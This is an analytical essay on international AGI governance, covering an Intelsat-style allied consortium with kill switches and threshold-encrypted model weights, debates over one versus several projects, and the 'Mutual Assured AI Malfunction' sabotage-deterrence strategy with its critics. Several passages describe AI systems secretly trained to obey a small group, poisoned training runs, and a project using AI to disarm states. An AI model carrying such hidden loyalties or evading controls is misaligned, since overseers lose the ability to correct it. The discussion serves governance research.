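MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount the history of Intelsat, the original consortium, in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s, the American government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries. In August 1962, Congress passed a law creating a company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite system with other nations. Two years later, the United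 States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements.

Each country's votes depended on its use of the system, which negotiators first estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii increased the American share. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so these decisions also needed some European votes. For budgets, launches and certain other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members still disagreed after 60 days. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

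Members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return they earned income on their investment and had free access to the system's inventions and technical data. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies through competitive contracts. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969.

The United States obtained favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and created a procedure for approving separate satellite systems. Intelsat later lost business to domestic and regional satellites and to fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001.

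MacAskill copies the two-stage approach. His treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will sometimes share control of a strategic technology that it could build alone, but much weaker evidence that a renegotiation would work after AGI. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which gave the Europeans a stronger position in the later talks. An AI lead might grow instead, and Forethought concedes that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. The commitment problem applies here too, because five years after AGI the leading member might no longer need anything from its partners. The permanent terms should therefore be settled before the project succeeds.

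Intelsat also never had to stop outsiders from building satellites. The Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971, which stayed small and threatened nobody, and national armed forces kept their own satellite networks. An AGI consortium would have to prevent rival projects and handle a technology of great military value, so Intelsat is least helpful as a model for the ban on rival projects.

### The advantages and costs of a small membership

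The most obvious advantage of limiting membership to allies is faster negotiation. The United States kept the Intelsat negotiations out of the United Nations because it feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to demand one vote per nation. The European governments negotiated as a bloc, which further reduced the number of parties. AGI negotiations could be slower, however, because the allies now have more to bargain with than the radio frequencies and ground stations that satellites required. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines needed to produce advanced chips.

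Control of those supplies is the other main advantage, since members could deny chips to countries that broke the rules. Belfield (2024) proposes a similar design partly for this reason in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His partnership would combine the American government, its allies and leading companies. Allies would help pay for computing clusters, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and contribute researchers, energy and chipmaking equipment.

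Belfield thinks "CERN for AI", as such a project is often called, is a poor analogy. CERN and the International Space Station could include rivals because they were mainly scientific and had little military use. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, given the risk of espionage. CERN also cannot forbid other countries from building particle accelerators, so a laboratory modelled on it would not be an exclusive consortium. Belfield's preferred precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, which has a main contractor and three tiers of partner countries, although he notes its notorious delays and cost overruns. His plan would begin with a pilot and absorb the remaining projects only later.

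Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, resistance to misuse, peacefulness and avoiding an adversarial race, but below a national project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. Those for peacefulness and avoiding a race are the least convincing, because a bloc that controlled most of the chip supply could frighten China more than the United States alone would.

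*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. An American-led monopoly would make that story much easier to believe, and could also give China a reason to sabotage the project. The offer of good standing is supposed to reduce both dangers, but its value depends on the countries that would hold the advantage, because they would vote on whether China was still in good standing.

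The allies would depend heavily on the United States, which would have most of the founders' equity, half of the computing power and probably the companies doing the work. They could threaten to withhold equipment or start their own project. Belfield considers a project without the United States a second-best option, partly because Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China. MacAskill replies that the threats might not need to be very credible, since the plan would require few concessions from the United States. This is true of the voting shares, but the safeguards that would protect the allies from American control would require larger concessions.

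### Who would command the systems

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar consider the possibility that a successful consortium might be more powerful than any of its members. Every AGI project must decide what values and limits to train into its systems, usually by writing a document called a model specification. By default, the project's governing board would interpret the document and could change it, so the board would control the AGI and the systems that followed it. If AI progress then became fast enough, the project might be able to disarm other states and prevent anyone from catching up, which would in effect make it a world government.

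Outside checks weaken as the project grows. A government can take over a company that is becoming too powerful. Other countries can threaten a government building AGI alone, or refuse to sell it chipmaking equipment. An allied consortium would already own the supply chain and face fewer possible opponents. MAGIC would face fewer still, because nearly every country might belong to it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also warns that a global project could become powerful compared with any one signatory.

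Both kinds of consortium would therefore rely on internal checks. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that several governments are safer than one because each fears domination by the others and can resist a member that becomes authoritarian. They prefer a coalition of democracies to worldwide control. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. The 31% average is not very reassuring, because the United States would hold 52% of the equity and safety would depend mostly on whether the other members could stop it.

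MacAskill proposes two physical safeguards. Every founding member's leader would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models' weights, the numbers that training produces and without which the models cannot run. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

One suitable method is Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows one point on the line. Two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about it, since a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. For a threshold of six, the line is replaced by a polynomial curve of degree five, which takes six points to determine, so the Five Eyes states together would be one point short of finding the key.

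Encryption protects stored weights better than weights in use. A data centre normally needs a usable copy of a model to run it, and that copy might be on American soil. If the American government seized the data centre before anyone used a kill switch, it could get the model despite the encryption.

Kill switches carry a risk of false shutdowns. If any founder could use them alone, and each had a 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake or after a cyberattack, the chance of a false shutdown would be about 17% per year. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce that risk but slow the response to a real seizure. In *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's footnoted version of the plan, MacAskill acknowledges that the United States might not accept shared kill switches. His alternative would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy them if others broke the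 agreement. This would be easier for the United States to accept but would protect the other founders less, because if ownership followed the founders' equity, the eight allies could destroy only 22% of the chips.

None of this would necessarily stop a small group inside the project from secretly training the AI to obey them, and the governments with the kill switches might not notice. The draft treaty suggests rules against AI that is loyal to one person or country, but someone with access and expertise would have to check for it, which would be especially difficult in MAGIC's divided and secretive laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) draws on expert interviews to describe seven safeguards for a government-run project. It warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than the present system does.

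### Whether several projects would be safer

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar conclude that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though they stress how uncertain they are.

If there were several projects, experts at one could expose secret loyalties or other misconduct at another. Competition would also push developers to sell their best systems, giving the rest of society access to similar abilities, whereas a monopoly could keep its best model for itself. Davidson and Hadshar concede that a monopoly could have rules to prevent this, but ask what would make it follow them once it had enormous power. Competitors provide a check that a project can't remove by changing its own rules.

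Davidson and Hadshar find the usual arguments for centralisation weaker than they look. One project would end the race between Western companies, but regulation might also slow that race, and companies sometimes compete to be safer. A single project could have better security, but it would attract more serious attacks. Combining American computing power might increase the lead over China, but they expect China to respond by centralising too, which they think would probably intensify the race. They admit they could be wrong, particularly if governments can properly secure only one project or cannot regulate several.

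By contrast, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that centralisation may be crucial for the government to keep control of society, because advanced AI could give its owners great economic and military power. MacAskill and Hadshar add that a private AGI might answer to its company's chief executive, who could outwit or ignore the board. Several companies are a good check on one another only while none is far ahead.

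The answer therefore depends largely on how quickly a leading developer could extend its lead. If AI research automated itself and produced superintelligence within months, a small lead could become permanent. Several projects would then become one anyway, and it would be better for several governments to control it than for one company or government. If progress were slower, competitors would have time to copy, expose and restrain the leader, which would favour several regulated projects. MacAskill has become more hesitant about his own plan for similar reasons. He now thinks it more likely that a software-driven acceleration would be relatively mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI safe.

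Some designs would preserve some competition. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a central project that does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares models close to its best with companies that adapt and sell them. If several projects remained, the leader could be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would limit its lead but give thieves more copies to steal, so it makes more sense if concentrated power is a greater danger than the spread of the models.

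In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies and encouraging people around the world to buy their shares. Each company's host government would regulate it, and further agreements would reduce the risk of expropriation. Bostrom argues that this would be more practical than an Intelsat-style project, especially if AGI is near. Critics object that it may not work or may achieve too little. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and criticisms*, he replies that the fair comparison is with other politically feasible options, such as a national crash programme or no plan at all. His model would spread profits more widely than control, since a foreign shareholder could grow rich from AGI without having a kill switch, part of the decryption key or any say over how the host government used the technology.

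## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A government with no share, vote or kill switch in a foreign AGI project could still stop the project by damaging it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

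In 2024, according to Rendall and colleagues, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were arguing partly against this kind of national race. They think such a programme would typically end in extreme escalation, because other powers would respond before it succeeded.

### Why a state would intervene

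The argument starts from the premise that states have a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, whether or not they expect the rival to keep control of it. The rival may be able to use the system to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the system and endanger everyone, including itself.

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gives the example of a company with about 200 researchers, which might run 100,000 copies of an AI that works at a hundred times human speed. On paper, that is the labour of ten million people, or 50,000 times the original staff. Progress would probably speed up by far less,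 because research also needs computers for experiments and many copies would duplicate one another's work. But even a small fraction of that 50,000-fold increase could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one.

A lead in AI could give a state what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every field of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect a state with sole access to superintelligence to develop new weapons faster than others could respond, and perhaps to undermine nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through.

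They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence had devised them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney similarly doubts that an early superintelligence could disable a whole nuclear arsenal, since it might miss dozens of warheads. These doubts weaken the case for MAIM only somewhat, because governments act on what they fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that the danger could preoccupy national security officials while the technical question remained open.

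The risk that a rival loses control would alarm more countries, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the builder's allies to be gravely concerned.

The dilemma leaves out the case where a rival keeps control of its system but the system is only slightly better than everyone else's. Delaney stresses that a country's supremacy depends on the size of its lead rather than on any fixed level of ability, so China would probably keep its power if its systems stayed nearly as good as American ones. A state that expects to fall far behind therefore has the strongest motive for sabotage. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because Russia has no other way to compete.

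### From espionage to strikes on data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the possible measures escalate from espionage, through covert sabotage and cyberattacks, to physical strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists destroying chip supply chains among the most extreme measures. Delaney adds the use of nuclear weapons, but considers it much less likely than cyberattacks.

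Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons to think sabotage would work. Frontier projects need billions of dollars of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and effort away from research. This argument is about the near term, and the weaknesses that MAIM depends on may not last.

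According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a regime of this kind could involve attacks of growing severity, or the threat alone could lead states to police themselves. Deterrence succeeds only if states police themselves. Once attacks begin, states must hope that the fighting stops while it is still limited.

### The forecast and the recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a descriptive claim, that states are already in MAIM or heading for it, and a prescriptive one, that states should stabilise it. Their wording of the descriptive claim varies. In the abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy*, they write that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In the summary, the superpowers are "already approaching" it, and in an answer to a common question, MAIM "may soon exist". *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion article that presented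 the paper to general readers, predicts that MAIM will become the default as nations recognise the possibility. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later. He did not claim that China was already thinking this way.

The more cautious wording is easier to defend. Data centres were vulnerable in early 2025, but a threat deters developers only if they expect sabotage and change their plans. Hendrycks's own remark implies that China had not yet taken up the idea.

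Delaney treats the descriptive claim as a forecast and divides it into three premises, with the United States as the builder and China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects this, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three premises hold.

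These figures are one researcher's judgement. The 25% also excludes any case in which the United States holds back simply because it expects to be attacked, since the middle premise requires attacks that cause a delay. Such a case would count in favour of MAIM because the threat alone would have worked.

A standoff could be likely and still be bad, so the recommendation needs a separate defence. Delaney says the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a future shared with China is worth, and how likely researchers are to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, but anyone who expects MAIM to lead to nuclear winter should oppose it.

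### Restraint without trust or a treaty

MAIM is meant to let rivals restrain one another without trust, a treaty or a common enforcer. It deals most directly with the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. MacAskill's consortium would offer outsiders a similar promise. Under MAIM, an outsider does not have to believe the promise if it can disable the project before the promise matters.

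Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's project before anyone has won the race, since retaliation afterward may come too late. No world authority has to order the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say the minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaties, though they think more stable forms would include verification and enforcement.

MAIM relies on each state being able to see what its rival is building and to sabotage it, rather than on trust. That monitoring is itself difficult. Most countries can neither monitor nor sabotage a great power's project, so they would depend on the great powers to restrain one another, and would have no say in when the sabotage began or how far it went.

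Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the MAIM standoff will eventually lead to treaties. They think wary rivals would refuse a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and that the tools of deterrence would let them do both.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The acronym alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power could still destroy its attacker after being attacked. Hendrycks told Frazier that the name was largely meant to make this allusion and that the two ideas differ in many ways.

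The most important difference is that nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to punish an attack after it happens, while MAIM relies on a threat to stop a bid for superintelligence from succeeding. Strategists call these deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, which is a closer parallel in structure. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both have them, so sabotage between them would carry a risk of nuclear retaliation that the Iranian case did not.

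Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment, so it is stable when each side's weapons can survive an attack, which is why states hide missiles in submarines. MAIM relies on denial instead, so its stability depends on AI projects being vulnerable to attack. Its best nuclear parallel may be the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to remain vulnerable by limiting their missile defences.

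Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because a builder that expects to lose its project has a reason to hold back no matter who would sabotage it. This is correct for deterrence by denial. But they also want early, limited attacks to communicate a rival's growing discomfort, and an anonymous attack does that poorly.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the contrast between a nuclear standoff and a race to AGI in mathematical form. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike. Let *V* be its gain if the strike succeeds, *π* the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* a cost that the state pays in any case. The strike is worthwhile only if

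*V* > [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if success would bring a gain of more than 1,020. If the chance falls to 10%, the required gain rises to 9,100. A larger *D* also raises the required gain, so the destructiveness of nuclear war helps to deter a strike.

In the paper's model of a race to AGI, no state can credibly threaten to retaliate, and a state cannot make a global catastrophe less likely by waiting. The severity of the catastrophe, *D*, therefore does not affect the point at which a state chooses to deploy its AGI. MAIM is meant to supply the missing threat by having rivals threaten sabotage before the race ends. This gives the builder something to fear, but the builder may go ahead anyway.

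### When a credible threat does not deter

In a simple example with illustrative numbers, one state is building superintelligence and its rival is deciding whether to sabotage the project.

The rival strikes if *s* × *L* is greater than *R*, where *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, *L* is the loss the rival avoids if it does, and *R* is the harm the rival expects from the builder's retaliation. If *s* is 0.6, *L* is 100 and *R* is 40, the strike prevents an expected loss of 60 and brings an expected harm of 40. The threat is credible because the rival would be better off carrying it out.

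The builder stops only if its expected gain is less than *K*, the cost of trying. The expected gain is (1 − *s*) × *G*, where *G* is the gain if the project survives and 1 − *s* is the chance that it does. If *G* is 200 and *K* is 50, the builder goes ahead at *s* = 0.6, where the expected gain is 80, but stops at *s* = 0.8, where it is 40.

With these numbers, the rival is willing to strike when its chance of success is above 40%, but the builder stops only when that chance is above 75%.

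| Chance that sabotage would succeed | Rival | Builder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Does not strike | Builds | An unopposed attempt at superintelligence |
| Between 40% and 75% | Strikes | Builds | Sabotage, followed by retaliation |
| Above 75% | Would strike | Stops | Deterrence |

In the middle range, both states understand each other perfectly and still end up in a conflict. The underlying reason, according to Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a state is about as badly off if it halts its project as if a rival destroys it, since it loses the programme either way. In the example, the payoffs for a builder that stops and one that tries and fails differ only by *K*.

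Timing matters because *K* includes only what the builder has yet to spend. If it has already spent 40 of the 50, it compares the expected gain with a remaining cost of 10, and the chance of sabotage must reach 95% before stopping is as good as carrying on. A threat that would have worked at the start may therefore fail near the end, when the rival making it is most frightened.

The rival could still deter the builder despite the gap between 60% and 75%. If it could strike twice, with an independent 60% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success would be 84%, and the builder would stop. The attempts may not be independent, though, because the builder might improve its defences after the first. A punishment for trying, or a reward for stopping, would also work if it was worth more than 30 to the builder. TIME's article seems to refer to punishment when it urges the United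 States to make clear that a destabilising project will provoke "retaliation". That would make MAIM a mixture of denial and punishment, and bring it closer to the nuclear model.

In this example, the builder could also make a strike no longer worthwhile by protecting its data centres until sabotage had less than a 40% chance of success. If the chance stayed at 60%, it could instead threaten retaliation severe enough to raise *R* above 60. Critics have other reasons to doubt that the threats would prevent conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a failed deterrent can slow a determined builder.

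### Measures to stabilise the standoff

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect threats alone to be stable. They suggest several ways for states to replace unplanned pre-emption with something more orderly.

| Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Set out an escalation ladder and discuss red lines | Each side knows what would provoke sabotage and can tell a limited attack from the start of a war |
| Improve espionage and cyberattacks | States get earlier warning and can avoid physical strikes |
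| Build data centres away from cities | Sabotage harms fewer bystanders |
| Avoid drastic protection of AI projects against sabotage | Neither side can escape the threat |
| Add transparency and verification, such as AI-assisted inspections | States rely less on guesswork and spies |

Red lines matter partly because AI has many ordinary uses. Hatz reports broad agreement among scholars that AI is a general-purpose technology and that competition over it is not, as a whole, an arms race. A rival that threatened every large data centre would threaten much of a modern economy. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore tie the threat to particular activities, above all a fully autonomous intelligence recursion, and reject "AGI" as too vague to serve as a trigger.

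Moving data centres away from cities follows the Cold War idea of city avoidance, in which the superpowers aimed their missiles at military bases instead of each other's populations. Hendrycks points out that a saboteur might only need to disable a data centre's power plant, which would do much more harm if the plant also supplied a city.

In the example above, this measure reduces *R* by making sabotage less provocative. If *R* falls from 40 to 20, the rival becomes willing to strike at a 20% chance of success instead of 40%, while the builder still holds out until that chance reaches 75%. So both sides fight over a wider range of probabilities, although each fight should be less destructive. Better cyberattacks have a clearer benefit because they raise *s*, which affects the builder's decision as well as the rival's. Remote sites therefore make most sense alongside measures that give sabotage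 a good chance of success.

Leaving projects exposed may be the hardest measure to sustain, because the leading state would have to refrain from defending its most valuable technology. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another's aircraft observe their territory, as evidence that rivals will sometimes give up secrecy for stability. But the flights did not give states the means to destroy what they observed, so the treaty is better evidence that states will accept observation than that they will accept vulnerability to sabotage.

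### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence, one of three parts of the strategy, applies to governments, which run large projects and have a great deal to lose. Terrorists might need only a stolen model and have no data centre worth attacking, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add a second part, nonproliferation. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter summary, *Superintelligence Strategy*, governments would track advanced chips and prevent smuggling, guard model weights like classified information, and have developers build in safeguards against misuse.

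Hendrycks uses biology to explain why restricting access to AI and threatening sabotage address different dangers. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses could help small groups threaten even a superpower, so the great powers share an interest in restricting access to it. They have little reason to sabotage each other over it, because biological weapons add less to the strength of a state that already has nuclear weapons.

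The third part, competitiveness, covers how a country can stay strong without trying to build superintelligence. It includes military use of AI, domestic chip factories that would reduce dependence on Taiwan, legal rules for AI agents, and policies to limit the political damage from automation. Hendrycks expects the United States and China to keep competing in fields such as robotics, drones and chips. MAIM would deter only competition that could let one of them win outright.

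The strategy's parts support one another in some ways but also conflict. Guarding model weights keeps them from terrorists, but very strong security would also hide a project from rival governments and make it harder to sabotage. Hendrycks thinks security capable of keeping out a superpower would take many years, damage competitiveness and make the standoff less stable. His strategy therefore needs security that stops criminals but lets China see inside, and a spy who can see inside may also be able to copy the weights. Domestic chip production creates a similar conflict because it would protect American supplies from a war over Taiwan, and Hendrycks and Khoja count the fragility of those supplies among the reasons rivals can stop a project.

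MAIM is also meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. In the interview, Hendrycks says states might accept superintelligence much later, if its benefits were clearly shared or several countries developed it together. Those states would then have to agree on membership, votes and profits, as the founders of a consortium would, and any great power that disliked the terms could still threaten to sabotage the project.

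## Whether threats of sabotage would prevent conflict

Many critics of MAIM accept that governments will want to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but doubt that threats of sabotage would lead to restraint rather than a series of attacks. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing a line. The state making the threat must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly, and the rival must believe that this state has both the means and the will to act. The threatened harm must outweigh the rival's gain, and the rival must weigh harms and gains when it decides what to do. Abecassis thinks MAIM has trouble meeting most of these conditions.

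### Where the line lies

Progress towards superintelligence comes in small steps, so it gives a rival no signal to attack as clear as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Suppose a rival would attack once AI had made a company's research ten times faster, and each new model sped up research by 20%. The company would pass that point with its 13th model, which would look much like the 12th.

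Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposed trigger, fully autonomous AI research, is a usable line, and that a line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down.

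Both examples show that a state can be vague about how it would respond. It is a bigger problem if nobody can tell whether the triggering event has happened. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but perhaps only a company's own staff would know how much of its research still needed people. A company could also cross the line by accident. MIRI's essay points out that a model trained to be a better programmer will probably also be better at AI research, that developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, and that further work after training can extend them.

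Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that threats of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can punish only the violations it detects, and it would need the inspections to detect them. A state could instead threaten a rival's other assets until the rival let inspectors in, but he notes that this would be an apparently unprecedented form of blackmail, which states would have reason to resist.

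Threats of sabotage do not depend entirely on agreed inspections, because spies can learn a good deal without them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and move to agreed inspections later. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but poor visibility can still prevent the threat of sabotage from working.

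### Whether there would be time to act

Abecassis also warns that automated research might reach superintelligence before anyone could detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, which would give rivals plenty of time.

Governments might use much of that time before they acted. If spies need four weeks to discover the research, leaders need five weeks to agree on a response, and the armed forces need three weeks to prepare, an attack comes after 12 weeks. That leaves about nine months if the final phase lasts a year, but almost no time if it lasts three months. A government that expects the shorter phase would have to prepare its attack in advance, and perhaps launch it on suspicion.

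A very slow final phase would also undermine MAIM, because rivals that could keep up would have little reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States. A lead of that size matters much more if research suddenly speeds up, so MAIM works best if the final phase is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to interrupt it.

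Leaders could also fail to act on the warning they get. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but also weakens the threat behind MAIM. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. This is a good reason to expect states to prepare for sabotage, but a weaker reason to expect them to carry it out, because a head of government would have to order an attack on a nuclear power.

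In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of separately written chapters, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether more time before AGI would make the world safer. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security. If Kreps is right, MAIM would prolong the most dangerous period, though its inspections and talks could make that period less ambiguous.

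### Data centres that survive an attack

A builder could put its data centres underground, spread a training run over many sites, or move the work elsewhere after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney think these options make it uncertain whether sabotage would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fortification would be expensive, and that a state which fortified its project and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. That conclusion is too strong, because a government might fortify a data centre to protect it from thieves or from the sabotage that MAIM threatens.

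Defenders have a difficult task because an attacker can choose the weakest target. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND lists possible targets that include laboratories, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. Protecting only some of these may achieve little. Mueller also notes that a low chance of success doesn't deter an attacker with almost nothing to lose. If a rival would avoid a loss of 100 by succeeding and expects only 2 in harm from retaliation, it gains on average from any attempt with more than a 2% chance of success. Even a well-defended project might therefore face constant minor attacks.

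Protecting AI projects would also change the kind of attack a rival considers. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Better physical and software security would remove the mildest options first, leaving the rival to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing.

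Delaney describes two further ways to damage a well-protected project. A saboteur could cheaply hide malicious code in a training run, or merely claim to have done so, and the builder might then be unable to trust its models with military work. Or an attacker could detonate a nuclear weapon high above the United States, which could destroy electronics over a vast area and set AI development back by years. The explosion would also cripple much of the power grid in a country with thousands of nuclear weapons, so the attacker could hardly expect a limited response.

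### A delay instead of a defeat

Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and return to an earlier saved copy. Abecassis expects most sabotage to slow a project without ending it. In tabletop exercises he took part in, where people play governments and AI companies, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret while both continued at a reduced speed. He had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in any of these exercises, though he admits the sample is small.

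If attacks stopped a project's work on three of every ten working days, a year's work would take about 17 months. If two rivals slow each other equally, the leader still wins, but later. If attacks slow only the leader, a delay of five or six months could erase an American lead of the size Wildeford and Delaney described.

Hendrycks and Khoja think delaying a state's AI development is worthwhile even if the state refuses to stop. They also hope to influence how it develops AI. If rivals threatened to sabotage only projects that use the most dangerous methods, the state might choose safer methods.

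Whether delaying an AI project is enough depends on what a state fears. A state that fears domination by a rival can use a six-month delay to catch up. According to one reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, even stealing a model could count as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. A state that fears losing control of AI gains much less if the builder or the thief continues development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* judges a regime of threatened sabotage likely to be safer than an arms race, but warns that states under it could still build misaligned systems.

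Some critics think the prize is so large that no realistic risk of failure could deter a builder. In the example used earlier to explain MAIM, a builder that stood to gain 200 stopped once sabotage had more than a 75% chance of success. If the builder stood to gain 2,000 and the cost were unchanged, the chance would have to be more than 97.5% to deter it. For a gain of 20,000, it would have to be more than 99.75%.

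Real leaders are probably more cautious than this calculation suggests. Abecassis concedes that the likely loss of a huge investment, or the start of a war, could deter them even when the expected gain favours going ahead. But he also thinks fear of losing the race could make them take risks they would normally refuse. Since the threat of delay alone seems too weak to deter such leaders, he expects MAIM to rely on attacks outside the AI industry, which would make escalation much harder to control.

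### Retaliation and haste

The target of sabotage might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case the American threat would deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

Hendrycks and Khoja report a related criticism by Rehman and colleagues, who called the threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". They reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that the saboteur is acting in self-defence. They expect norms to change, just as nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later became normal. But an attack leads to retaliation if the target considers it unjustified, however good the legal argument, so Washington and Beijing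 would have to accept the new norm before the first serious attack.

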